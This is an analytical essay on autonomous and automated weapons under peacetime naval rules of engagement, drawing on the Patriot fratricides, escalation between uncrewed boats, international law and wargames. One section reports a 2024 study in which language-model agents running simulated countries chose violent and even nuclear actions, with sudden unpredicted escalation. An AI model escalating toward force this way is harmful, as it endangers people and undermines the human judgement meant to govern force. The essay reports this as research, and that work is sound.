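If a ship's radar picks up a missile at 25 km, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. A boat doing 20 metres a second (about 39 knots) takes 100 seconds to cover 2 km.

Several steps take up part of this time, leaving less for a decision. The radar or camera must form a steady track, a person or program must identify the object, a crew may be entitled to a warning, and the weapon needs time to fire and hit. The step times in this table are assumptions for illustration.

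| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s | Boat at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrival | 83 s | 25 s | 100 s |
| Detect and track | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Identify | 10 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Warn and wait for a reaction | 0 s | 0 s | 45 s |
| Fire and hit | 15 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| Left for a decision | 53 s | None (5 s short) | 20 s |

An operator would have nearly a minute to think about the slower missile and no time for the faster one. The radar would have to detect the faster missile at 40 km to give the operator even ten seconds. A ship's own radar may be unable to do that if the missile flies just above the waves, because the horizon hides it until it is roughly 25 to 30 km away.

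The boat is far slower than either missile, but it leaves less time for a decision than the slower missile does, because the officer has to warn the people aboard. Earlier detection would solve this, but an automatic gun would not, since the other crew would still need their 45 seconds. In the strait, the officer first sees the fast boat when it is two nautical miles away and travelling at 35 knots, which leaves about two minutes after the same deductions.

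The number of missiles matters as well as their speed. One operator could make five ten-second decisions in 53 seconds, so ten slow missiles arriving together would be too many. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts near-autonomous operation against such mass attacks, although he is otherwise wary of it after working on air defence for the US Army for more than 35 years.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum decision time for operators, with an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion makes sense for fast missiles, but detecting a boat late would not justify a navy's using it to skip the minimum decision time.

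### What Phalanx and Aegis already do by themselves

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. A land version, part of a system called C-RAM, protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described C-RAM at an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

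The commander decides when to switch C-RAM on, watches it and can switch it off. The computer finds, tracks and selects the incoming rounds and fires at them. It receives constant updates on the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones where it may fire. C-RAM's own rounds destroy themselves in the air if they miss.

Hall said the system had shot down missiles and mortar rounds in hundreds of attacks since 2005, and the meeting heard that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. That is a good record, although it is the user's own account. When participants asked whether engagements were too fast for anyone to intervene, a speaker replied that C-RAM ran only for limited periods, which does not really answer the question. If the operator has only seconds to stop the gun, most of the human judgement goes into the decision to switch it on.

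Aegis, the combat system aboard the *Vincennes* and many other American warships, links radar, computers and missiles. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares "packages" of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. The crew therefore makes many decisions in port, and the captain chooses at sea when they apply.

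Automatic fire at a munition is easier to justify than automatic fire at a boat or aircraft with people aboard. A mortar round has nobody inside, cannot turn back after a warning, and follows a path that shows where it will land. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles, fires only if its computer calculates that the incoming munition would hit the vehicle. A similar calculation for a boat can predict where it will be if the helmsman keeps the same course and speed, but cannot establish what the helmsman intends.

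Some close-in weapons can engage aircraft and high-speed boats as well as missiles and rockets, according to the ICRC's background paper for the meeting. A single "automatic" switch is therefore too crude for peacetime ROE. An officer who turns it on because rockets are falling has not decided whether the gun may fire on boats, and the software should not treat the switch as permission to do so.

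### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Separate settings for munitions are only safe if the computer can tell a munition from an aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice mistook friendly aircraft for munitions, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 and killing three aircrew. This happened in a war, but the Patriot crews were supervising an automatic weapon among large numbers of friendly aircraft, as a peacetime crew would be.

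In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there is little friendly traffic. The Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and the Army came to trust it.

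In the first shooting, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot units had no general air defence task in 2003, but they could fire at such missiles in self-defence. The crew would have been allowed to fire if the classification had been correct.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18 instead.

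The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its defended areas, and judged its missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft worked very poorly. The crews followed largely automatic procedures and had been trained to trust the software. With some 60 Patriot units operating, even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere.

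Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The crews were not always short of time. The Iraqi missiles took three to seven minutes to reach their targets, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), but crews had less time than that because their radar had to find the missile first.

Hawley blames the way the Army used people as much as the software. An Army general had asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. The officer watching the patrol boat would have the same job, probably with longer stretches of boredom, so a stop button would be a weak reason to give the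 boat wider authority.

### What an advance authorisation has to fix

An advance authorisation permits a system to respond in a stated way if stated conditions arise. An order such as "defend the ferry" would be too vague, because software needs exact conditions and the people who approve the authorisation need to know what they are approving. The table gives an example for a gun on the patrol boat that may shoot down missiles.

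| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must happen first | An object in flight will hit the patrol boat or the ferry within 30 seconds |
| Target class | What the gun may fire at | Missiles and rockets, never boats or crewed aircraft |
| Area | Where it may fire | Within 3 km of the patrol boat, outside the air corridor |
| Duration | How long the automatic mode may run | Ten minutes after each activation |
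| Permitted response | What it may do | Fire at the object, but not at whoever launched it |
| Expiry | When the whole permission lapses | 18:00, or earlier if the boat loses contact for a set time |

Duration is how long the gun may stay on each time, and expiry is when the permission to switch it on ends. An officer may switch the gun on several times, for ten minutes each, before the permission expires, but nobody may switch it on after that.

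American weapons from the Cold War and after show why an autonomous weapon's search needs limits on area and duration. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, contrasts two of them in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). CAPTOR was a mine that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and there were no civilians at that depth. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer.

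The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* does not apply to unarmed craft. Rules of engagement for an unarmed boat would still need the same six limits on acts such as shadowing a warship or entering disputed water.

### Whether an early decision is a judgement of necessity

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that the supposed rule requiring a human in the loop does not exist. But a state that uses force outside armed conflict also has to show that the force was necessary, so it matters whether a decision made hours in advance can establish that force is necessary when it is used.

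Several writers think an early human decision can be enough, at least for some purposes. Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College told the ICRC's meeting that the decision need not come shortly before the attack. His test is whether people can reasonably predict that the machine will comply with the law. Similarly, Work would let a weapon complete a sequence on its own once a person has deliberately started it.

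Schuller and Work are writing about armed conflict, in which an enemy tank that is a lawful target at six in the morning is normally still one at noon. In peacetime, the justification for force depends on what people do, so a commander who authorises it at six is deciding before the people in the other boat have done anything to justify it.

*Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) examines a state's right of self-defence under Article 51, which is closer to the peacetime problem. Kleczkowska argues that an autonomous weapon detects things that match criteria people gave it, rather than really choosing targets. On this view, the legality of its use depends mainly on how people programmed it and whether they activated it in the right circumstances.

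The article also accepts that necessity and proportionality depend on conditions at the time of the attack, and that designers cannot foresee them all. This is in tension with its previous claim, because a system programmed well at six may still use force that is unnecessary at noon.

Kleczkowska distinguishes intercepting an attack from striking first. In Kleczkowska's view, systems that shoot down incoming missiles are lawful because the attack has already begun. For an anticipatory strike, programmers would have to specify how a weapon picks a target when nobody has attacked, and how it determines that force is the last resort. Kleczkowska sees no workable way to do this and would have a person authorise any such strike.

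This distinction also works for ROE if one asks what could happen between the decision and the shot to change the decision. Suppose the officer decides at six that the gun may destroy any rocket about to hit the ferry, and a rocket appears at noon. The decision still holds, because hardly anything the officer could have learned since six would justify letting the rocket hit. An aircraft might be in the line of fire, but the computer can check that against flight data, as C-RAM does.

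Now suppose the officer decides at six that the gun may fire at any boat that ignores two warnings and comes within 500 metres. At noon a boat does both. The officer might now see that the helmsman has collapsed or that there are children aboard, or might know that the ferry has left and nobody is in danger. Any of these facts would change the decision to fire. At six the officer approved firing at any boat that fit a description, but did not judge that shooting at this boat was necessary.

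ROE for human guards are also written in advance, as a supporter of advance authorisation could point out. But they usually only permit a guard to fire, so the guard can still look at the person and decide not to. Software fires whenever its conditions are met, so an advance authorisation has to include the reasons for holding fire as well as the reasons for firing. For boats with people aboard, the list of reasons for holding fire has no obvious end.

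The delay also matters, because few of the relevant facts can change in the ten seconds after an officer judges a particular boat, but nearly all of them can change within six hours.

### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, covering events too fast for a person to follow or too slow to hold anyone's attention. The model is the advance care directive, a long-standing medical document in which patients record which treatments to give or withhold if illness later leaves them unable to decide.

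Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would work through encounters in simulation, slowing down a missile attack or speeding up a month of quiet patrolling so that a person could judge each choice. They would also decide when the system should not act, including whether a vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help people in a stranded boat. A commander would then sign the directive and take responsibility for what the system did under it.

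This is better than leaving the choices to a programmer, because a named person has to consider them without time pressure. It would also give investigators something to compare with what happened. Devitt is a philosopher and cognitive scientist, not a lawyer, and leaves the legal form to each country.

However, Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions that planners understand well, and will not revise earlier decisions. This is a fair answer for a gun that fires only at rockets, but the inability to reconsider is a weakness in a machine patrolling among fishing boats, where events may develop in ways that planners did not foresee.

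Military and medical directives also differ in consent. A patient signs a directive about their own treatment, and doctors or relatives interpret it at the bedside. The people in the fast boat never consented to the patrol boat's directive, and nobody aboard the patrol boat can interpret it for them, so a military directive needs stricter limits than a medical one.

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain, including the authorised missions, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, safety procedures, lines of responsibility and records for later review, but the list does not include an expiry date. Patients can normally revoke their directives while they can still decide, but a government may be unable to revoke a boat's directive if the boat's radio has failed.

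### When the rules change while a boat is out of contact

Suppose a government receives a report of an imminent attack by explosive boats and gives the patrol boat more authority over other boats than the argument from necessity supports. The day goes as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The government permits the patrol boat to fire at the engine of any boat that ignores a hail and a flare and comes within 500 metres |
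| 10:00 | The patrol boat loses contact with the shore |
| 13:00 | The government learns that the report was false and withdraws the permission, but the message does not get through |
| 13:20:00 | The patrol boat's camera picks up a boat 2 km away, approaching at 20 metres a second |
| 13:21:15 | The boat has ignored a hail and a flare and is 500 metres away |
| 13:21:40 | The boat will reach the patrol boat if neither changes course |

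What happens at 13:21:15 depends on how the planners decided to handle lost contact. The next table compares three choices. Under the stricter set of rules, the patrol boat may hail, show lights, withdraw and shoot down missiles, but may not fire at boats.

| Authority after losing contact | If an angler is aboard | If the boat is an explosive drone |
|---|---|---|
| Persists until contact returns | The patrol boat fires, and may kill the angler | The patrol boat fires, and probably stops the drone |
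| Expires after two hours, at 12:00 | It does not fire | It does not fire, and may be lost |
| Falls back to the stricter set at 10:00 | It moves away without firing | It gains time by moving away, but may still be lost |

If the authority persists, the patrol boat shoots at the angler 21 minutes after the government withdrew permission. A crewed ship out of contact would have the same outdated orders, but its captain might notice the fishing rods. The withdrawal does not settle whether the shot is lawful, because ROE can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise force that the law prohibits.

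Expiry protects the angler here only because the planners chose a short enough period. If they had allowed four hours, the permission would have lasted until 14:00 and the patrol boat would have fired. If the government changes the rules just after contact fails, a boat can keep using withdrawn authority for the whole expiry period. With a very short period, an opponent could jam the radio, wait for the permission to lapse and then approach. Plain expiry would also end the permission to shoot down missiles, which the government never meant to withdraw.

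The stricter set avoids that gap and gives the patrol boat an alternative to firing. Withdrawing at 25 knots would stretch the 100 seconds to about four minutes and 40 seconds, and an angler would probably not follow. A real attacker may still destroy the patrol boat, but the boat has no crew. If a ferry depends on the patrol boat for protection, the government should send a crewed ship when contact fails, or keep the ferry in port.

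A fallback set can also go out of date. The 13:00 message might have announced a deal with a neighbouring state to keep armed vessels out of the northern half of the strait, and the patrol boat might withdraw into that area. Planners should therefore limit the set to acts that their government would permit on almost any day, and plan the retreat route through their country's own undisputed waters. If the government loosens the rules instead, the boat will be more restrained than necessary until contact returns.

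A system can be in contact with its commanders and still not follow the new rules. The Patriot units were in contact when their commanders introduced the second look, but they stayed in automatic mode, so a routine order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq had no more missiles for it to shoot down.

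## How an incident between autonomous systems could escalate

A government that writes an advance authorisation controls only one side of an encounter. If the fast boat in the strait is an armed, uncrewed craft from a neighbouring state, that state's planners have also written an authorisation, and neither government has seen the other's. The two boats could exchange fire even if both followed sensible orders and nothing malfunctioned.

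### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Strategists sort escalation by what people intended. It is deliberate if a government knowingly raises the stakes, as when it orders the patrol boat to sink the neighbour's boat to show resolve. It is inadvertent if people take a step on purpose but don't expect the other side to find it so threatening, as when an officer switches on fire-control radar only as a warning. It is accidental if nobody in authority intended the step, as with the Patriot launch that followed an order to ready the launchers.

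The idea of inadvertent escalation comes from Cold War thinking, and *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) revisits it for AI. An article on nuclear risk in War on the Rocks, a national security website, also lists "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party sets two others against each other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) gives an example involving Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Militants could put a radar on a school roof to draw a Harpy into striking first. Smugglers with a cheap transmitter might try something similar in the strait.

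Better testing and maintenance should reduce accidents, but they would do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because every machine involved may be working as its designers intended.

### How two cautious boats could start shooting

Suppose both governments let their boats fire on an armed, uncrewed vessel that shows hostile intent, because they expect nobody to die. Each side's software labels a vessel hostile if it is closing in and doing two of three things: aiming a weapon, using fire-control radar or jamming. The boats then approach each other in disputed water.

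| Time | What happens | Why the orders allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The patrol boat detects the neighbour's boat 3 km away and turns towards it | The patrol boat's best camera faces forward |
| 8 s | The neighbour's boat points its gun at the patrol boat | Its best camera is fixed to the gun |
| 12 s | The patrol boat switches on its fire-control radar | The ROE permit this as a warning |
| 14 s | The neighbour's boat jams the radar | Jamming protects the boat and injures nobody |
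| 18 s | The patrol boat fires at the other boat's gun | A closing course, an aimed gun and jamming count as hostile intent |
| 20 s | The neighbour's boat fires back | It has suffered a hostile act |
| 45 s | The officers ashore each telephone a superior | Neither boat needed their approval to fire |

A lawyer could defend every step before the first shot as a precaution. The patrol boat's software counted the aimed gun and the jamming as two signs of the neighbour's intentions, but the boat's own turn had probably prompted the neighbour to aim the gun, and its radar had almost certainly prompted the jamming. A reaction that the boat provoked is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, and these rules don't account for that.

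People have also mistaken a signal for an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The crew had been out of contact for two days and believed the Americans were trying to sink them. According to Leys, the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and had advance permission to use them. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not think the Americans were attacking and refused his consent, which the launch required.

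Leys also compares military systems with two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other's set its price about 27% above. Each rule made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price by roughly 27% every round.

The same arithmetic gives a rough model of the boats. Suppose the patrol boat sets its alert level at *a* times the level it observes in the neighbour's boat, and the neighbour's boat sets its own at *b* times the level it observes in the patrol boat. Each full exchange then multiplies the level by *ab*. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.8, the level grows by 20% per exchange. At two seconds per exchange, it rises from 10 to more than 50 in 18 seconds, or nine exchanges. If *b* is only 0.5, the level falls by a quarter each time and the encounter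 de-escalates.

Real software would respond in jumps, but two conclusions should still hold. A navy cannot establish that its boat is safe by testing that boat by itself, because the outcome depends on how both boats respond. One navy can de-escalate the encounter on its own if its boat responds weakly enough.

### What the chain needs and what breaks it

The incident escalates this way only if precautions look like threats and the rules treat the other side's reactions as evidence of hostility. Both boats must also be allowed to fire without asking, and must do so before anyone ashore can intervene. A navy could prevent this escalation by mounting the camera separately from the gun, or by having the boat turn away from an unknown vessel instead of towards it. It could also require an officer's approval to fire when only the boat is at risk.

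Leys proposes a firmer rule for swarms, groups of autonomous craft that coordinate with one another. In a crisis, a swarm would have to wait until after the first attack to fire, unless waiting would endanger human life. If a missile battery's radar locked on to a swarm of drones and the software predicted the loss of 5 to 10 per cent of them, the drones could dodge but could not shoot until the missile had exploded.

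Under this rule, the patrol boat could not have fired at 18 seconds. The rule is stricter than Stamper's proposal, which would allow an on-the-spot defence. It also carries more risk for a single patrol boat than for a swarm, which can lose several members and keep operating. A government that can tolerate losing the boat should probably accept that risk in peacetime. If it can't, it should think carefully before sending the boat into disputed water alone.

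### Whether the state has attacked

After the exchange, the neighbouring government will want to know whether the coastal state has attacked it. That depends partly on whether the state is responsible for what the boat did, and the law on this is fairly settled. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in their official role, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The navy that armed the boat and sent it out is an organ of the state, though the boat itself is not.

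Leys expects governments to resist this conclusion. They might blame the manufacturer, or say the software went beyond the authority they gave it. Neither excuse is convincing, because the navy chose to deploy the weapon. A government would have a better case if hackers had taken control of the weapon, though the neighbour could still complain about poor security.

An honest mistake would not justify the coastal state's first shot. The International Court of Justice held in *Oil Platforms* that the necessity of self-defence is "strict and objective". If the neighbour's boat was not attacking, the coastal state had no attack to defend against, even if its software had reasonably classified the boat as attacking. Leys thinks autonomous weapons will strengthen this objective approach, because investigators can ask sailors what they believed but cannot usefully question software.

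Even if a state is responsible for an unlawful shot, the shot may not be an armed attack, which would give the neighbour a right of self-defence under Article 51. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court treated sending armed bands across a border as a possible armed attack, but not supplying weapons. Leys raises the possibility that, if an autonomous boat is a weapon and no commander ordered the particular shot, the shot would be treated like supplying weapons.

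This seems a poor fit for the strait, because the Court was discussing weapons that a state gives to somebody else to use, whereas the coastal state sent out its own armed boat. Leys accepts that courts might not apply the distinction so rigidly and suggests another argument. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held that local border encounters between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when people died. On that reasoning, the coastal state would owe reparation for a short exchange of fire between two uncrewed boats, but the neighbour could not lawfully respond with a wider military campaign. Governments that follow the American view of self-defence would disagree.

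Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks who has decided to fight if a machine begins hostilities without its government's knowledge. Just war theory, the philosophy of when war is justified, traditionally reserves that decision for a legitimate political authority. Phillips argues that even if the state authorised the machine in advance, the people in whose name a war begins should be able to veto it, which they cannot do if a machine has started it by itself.

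Phillips also considers dropping the requirement, since a machine might start fewer unjust wars than politicians do, and leaves open whether the law should change. The argument concerns conflicts with armed groups, and most patrol incidents do not begin a war. But the ICRC holds that even a minor skirmish between two states can create an armed conflict. If so, the patrol boat's burst could start one, and the coastal state would be responsible for a decision that nobody with the authority to start a conflict had made.

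A government can still say it did not intend the shot. Leys points out that leaders who want to avoid a war may prefer to blame a technical fault, because the public is less likely to demand revenge for an accident. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would, without accepting moral blame, pay for harm its autonomous weapons caused. Evidence makes an apology more believable, so Leys proposes that a weapon send its sensor data and a record of its decision to another system before it fires. But a state could also order a deliberate attack and blame it on a technical fault.

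### The case that uncrewed craft make crises safer

The exchange in the strait is hypothetical, and Leys knew of no real machine-speed clash of this kind in 2020. The opposing case rests partly on how governments and officers have responded to losing drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The muted American responses to Iran's and Russia's actions against US drones fit the same pattern.

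*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this pattern with 28 people who had military experience. They played seven games in teams of three to five, as American military planners helping a fictional ally in a dispute with its neighbour. The neighbour had fired a missile and shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

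All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

There were only seven games, but the split was unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have chosen strikes regardless of what they had lost, the chance of random assignment putting exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft games was 1 in 35.

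The four deaths alone could explain the result, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued.

This is good evidence that the loss of an uncrewed craft gives leaders more room for restraint. It is consistent with the 20-second exchange, because Lin-Greenberg's teams began their work after the shooting and had half an hour to talk. Governments may be able to let an incident pass if it wrecks two boats and causes no casualties. The danger is greater if the shooting continues until a crewed ship arrives, or if one of the boats hits a ferry.

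Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, argues that autonomous weapons can prevent escalation. A state could announce that its weapons would automatically engage any enemy vehicle, ship or aircraft more than 20 km inside its territory, and that nobody could override them. The 20 km buffer would spare soldiers who had lost their way, and an aggressor would know the consequences in advance. Aggressors could no longer rely on their victim's fear of escalation to advance a little at a time.

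Wood also sees autonomous weapons as an option between staying out of a war and joining it. A government could send them to a state under attack instead of sending its own troops. This argument depends on the aggressor treating the weapons as equipment, as Russia has largely done with other arms supplied to Ukraine.

Publishing limits is useful even for a boat that cannot fire by itself. If the neighbour's planners had known that the patrol boat used its radar as a warning, they might not have responded with jamming. Automatic fire behind a published line is much harder to apply to the strait. Both states claim the disputed water, so they don't agree on where the line is, and a jammer can cause errors in a boat's satellite navigation. Removing the override also removes the last chance to correct a mistake. Wood compares the system to a clearly marked minefield, but fences and signs did not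 settle the legal question in the European minefield cases.

Making incidents less dangerous may also make them more frequent. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force because it seems less risky. Lin-Greenberg largely agrees. He expects drones to produce more frequent but generally less intense confrontations, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. If uncrewed encounters were one-fifth as likely to become serious fights but happened ten times as often, the number of serious fights would double.

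### What wargames show about machines

Lin-Greenberg's drone had a remote pilot, so his wargames did not test what happens when software controls the drone. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, came closer to testing this with a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some used the settings to signal resolve. RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

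Wood describes the key incident differently. One side fired missiles only to demonstrate its power, and the other side's automatic defences fired back at the launch point. Wood says this did not cause escalation in the game. The two accounts may be compatible, since automatic return fire is an increase in force even if the players then go no further. No other event in these games more closely resembles the exchange in the strait. But it happened in one exploratory game, which can show that such an event is plausible but not how often it would happen.

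Restraint by a machine can also invite attack. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which a team playing China faced two American national security councils, one led by AI and the other by people. The AI-led council signalled that it aimed to minimise confrontation, and the Chinese team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The team backed down against the human-led council, which was more aggressive. The players on the Chinese team were American, so their choices may be weak evidence of how Beijing would act. Still, if a navy programs its patrol boats always to retreat, an adversary is likely to exploit that.

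*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes randomised crisis games run in early 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The differences had no observable effect on strategy. That is mildly reassuring about leaders' reactions to AI in general, but the games did not test two automatic systems reacting to each other.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations without human players in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight AI agents, each running a fictional country, chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five language models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations of 14 turns, each representing a day.

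They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. The table gives results for the neutral scenario. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
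| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

The score can mislead because it adds up actions. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest average because it took fewer actions, although it chose violence more often than the other three models with safety training. More worryingly, escalation came in sudden jumps that the researchers could not easily predict. No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns in any scenario.

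Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. All five models are several generations old, so their rates of violence are weak evidence about current models. The simulated countries could launch a cyberattack but could not hail a boat or turn away from it. The study is therefore more relevant to the advice an admiral's staff might seek from a language model after the exchange than to the 20-second exchange itself.

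Comparisons with people suggest caution about using language models as wargame players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in the same US-China crisis game. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the others. An article in *War on the Rocks* argues that wargames produce "fundamentally, human data", because players bring professional habits and beliefs that they may never put into words. If so, a navy cannot make up for a small sample simply by replacing its officers with language models and running a thousand games.

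In a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, League and Dawson discussed a wargame with AI players in which a border crisis escalated, and said the cause was still unknown. They want researchers to calibrate the AI players, change one factor at a time, and repeat the games often enough for statistical tests. For the strait, researchers would pair different sets of ROE and count how often the boats fire, but the main difficulty would be guessing the neighbour's rules.

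### Agreements on incidents at sea and in the air

Navies have dealt with this problem between crewed ships and aircraft. In 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, ships that shadow each other must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and aircraft commanders must take great care when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. The two sides also agreed to yearly reviews. A second agreement, in 1989, covered dangerous uses of lasers, interference with command networks and accidental entry into the other side's territory.

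A rule against aiming guns might have stopped the exchange in the strait at eight seconds. But the 1972 agreement binds only its two parties, and its definitions were written for crewed craft. It defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, which excludes drones. The wording of its rule on approaching aircraft therefore did not cover the American MQ-9 that a Russian fighter hit over the Black Sea in 2023. The agreement's definition of a warship resembles the one in the law of the sea, so it leaves the same doubt about whether a boat whose crew is ashore counts as one.

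In 2014 navies around the Pacific, including those of China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It advises commanders not to point guns or fire-control radar at ships they meet, and gives them standard signals to explain what they are doing. Software could easily send and recognise these signals, but the code is voluntary and has no rule for what an autonomous boat should do when the other side ignores one.

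Governments could extend these arrangements without a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Two navies could agree that their existing rules cover uncrewed craft, and add a signal that means nobody is aboard. They could also exchange the phone numbers of the officers in charge of each patrol area. In the strait, both officers had called their superiors by the 45-second mark, but neither had a way to call the other.

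## Writing rules of engagement into software

The two boats in that exchange opened fire under a rule in which engineers had defined "hostile intent" as a closing course plus two of three signs. Software can check those signs in milliseconds, but a boat can show them without intending to attack. Anyone who writes ROE into software has to replace words with tests in this way, which works much better for some words than for others.

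### One rule in a form that software can apply

Suppose the patrol boat's orders include this peacetime rule: warn first; use force only if hostile intent is confirmed and no lesser means will do. An engineer could let *W* stand for "the patrol boat has warned the other boat", *H* for "hostile intent is confirmed", *L* for "a lesser means would work" and *F* for "the patrol boat fires". The rule becomes:

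*F* only if *W* and *H* and not *L*

The words "only if" matter. The rule forbids firing when any of the three conditions fails, but it does not grant permission whenever all three hold. An engineer who writes "if" instead gives the boat an authority that its commander never issued. The permission has to come from another line, and the software also needs to know which line wins when two conflict. In this fuller version, earlier lines override later ones:

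1. Prohibition: do not fire while the officer's stop order is in force.
2. Prohibition: do not fire unless *W* and *H* are true and *L* is false.
3. Duty: hail any boat that comes within 1,000 metres on a closing course.
4. Permission: fire at a boat's engine if the officer has authorised it for that boat.
5. Default: otherwise do not fire, and alert the officer.

The *Basic Principles* make an exception for warnings that would cause a dangerous delay. To include this exception, the engineer would have to write it into line 2, along with a test for when delay is dangerous.

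| Words in the rule | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Warn" | Did the patrol boat send a hail and fire a flare? | Sensor: the boat's own log |
| "First" | Did the warning come before the shot? | Sensor: a clock |
| "Warn first", as a whole | Could the other crew notice, understand and obey in time? | Judgement |
| "Force" | Does a dazzling light or a jammer count? | Judgement, when drafting the rule |
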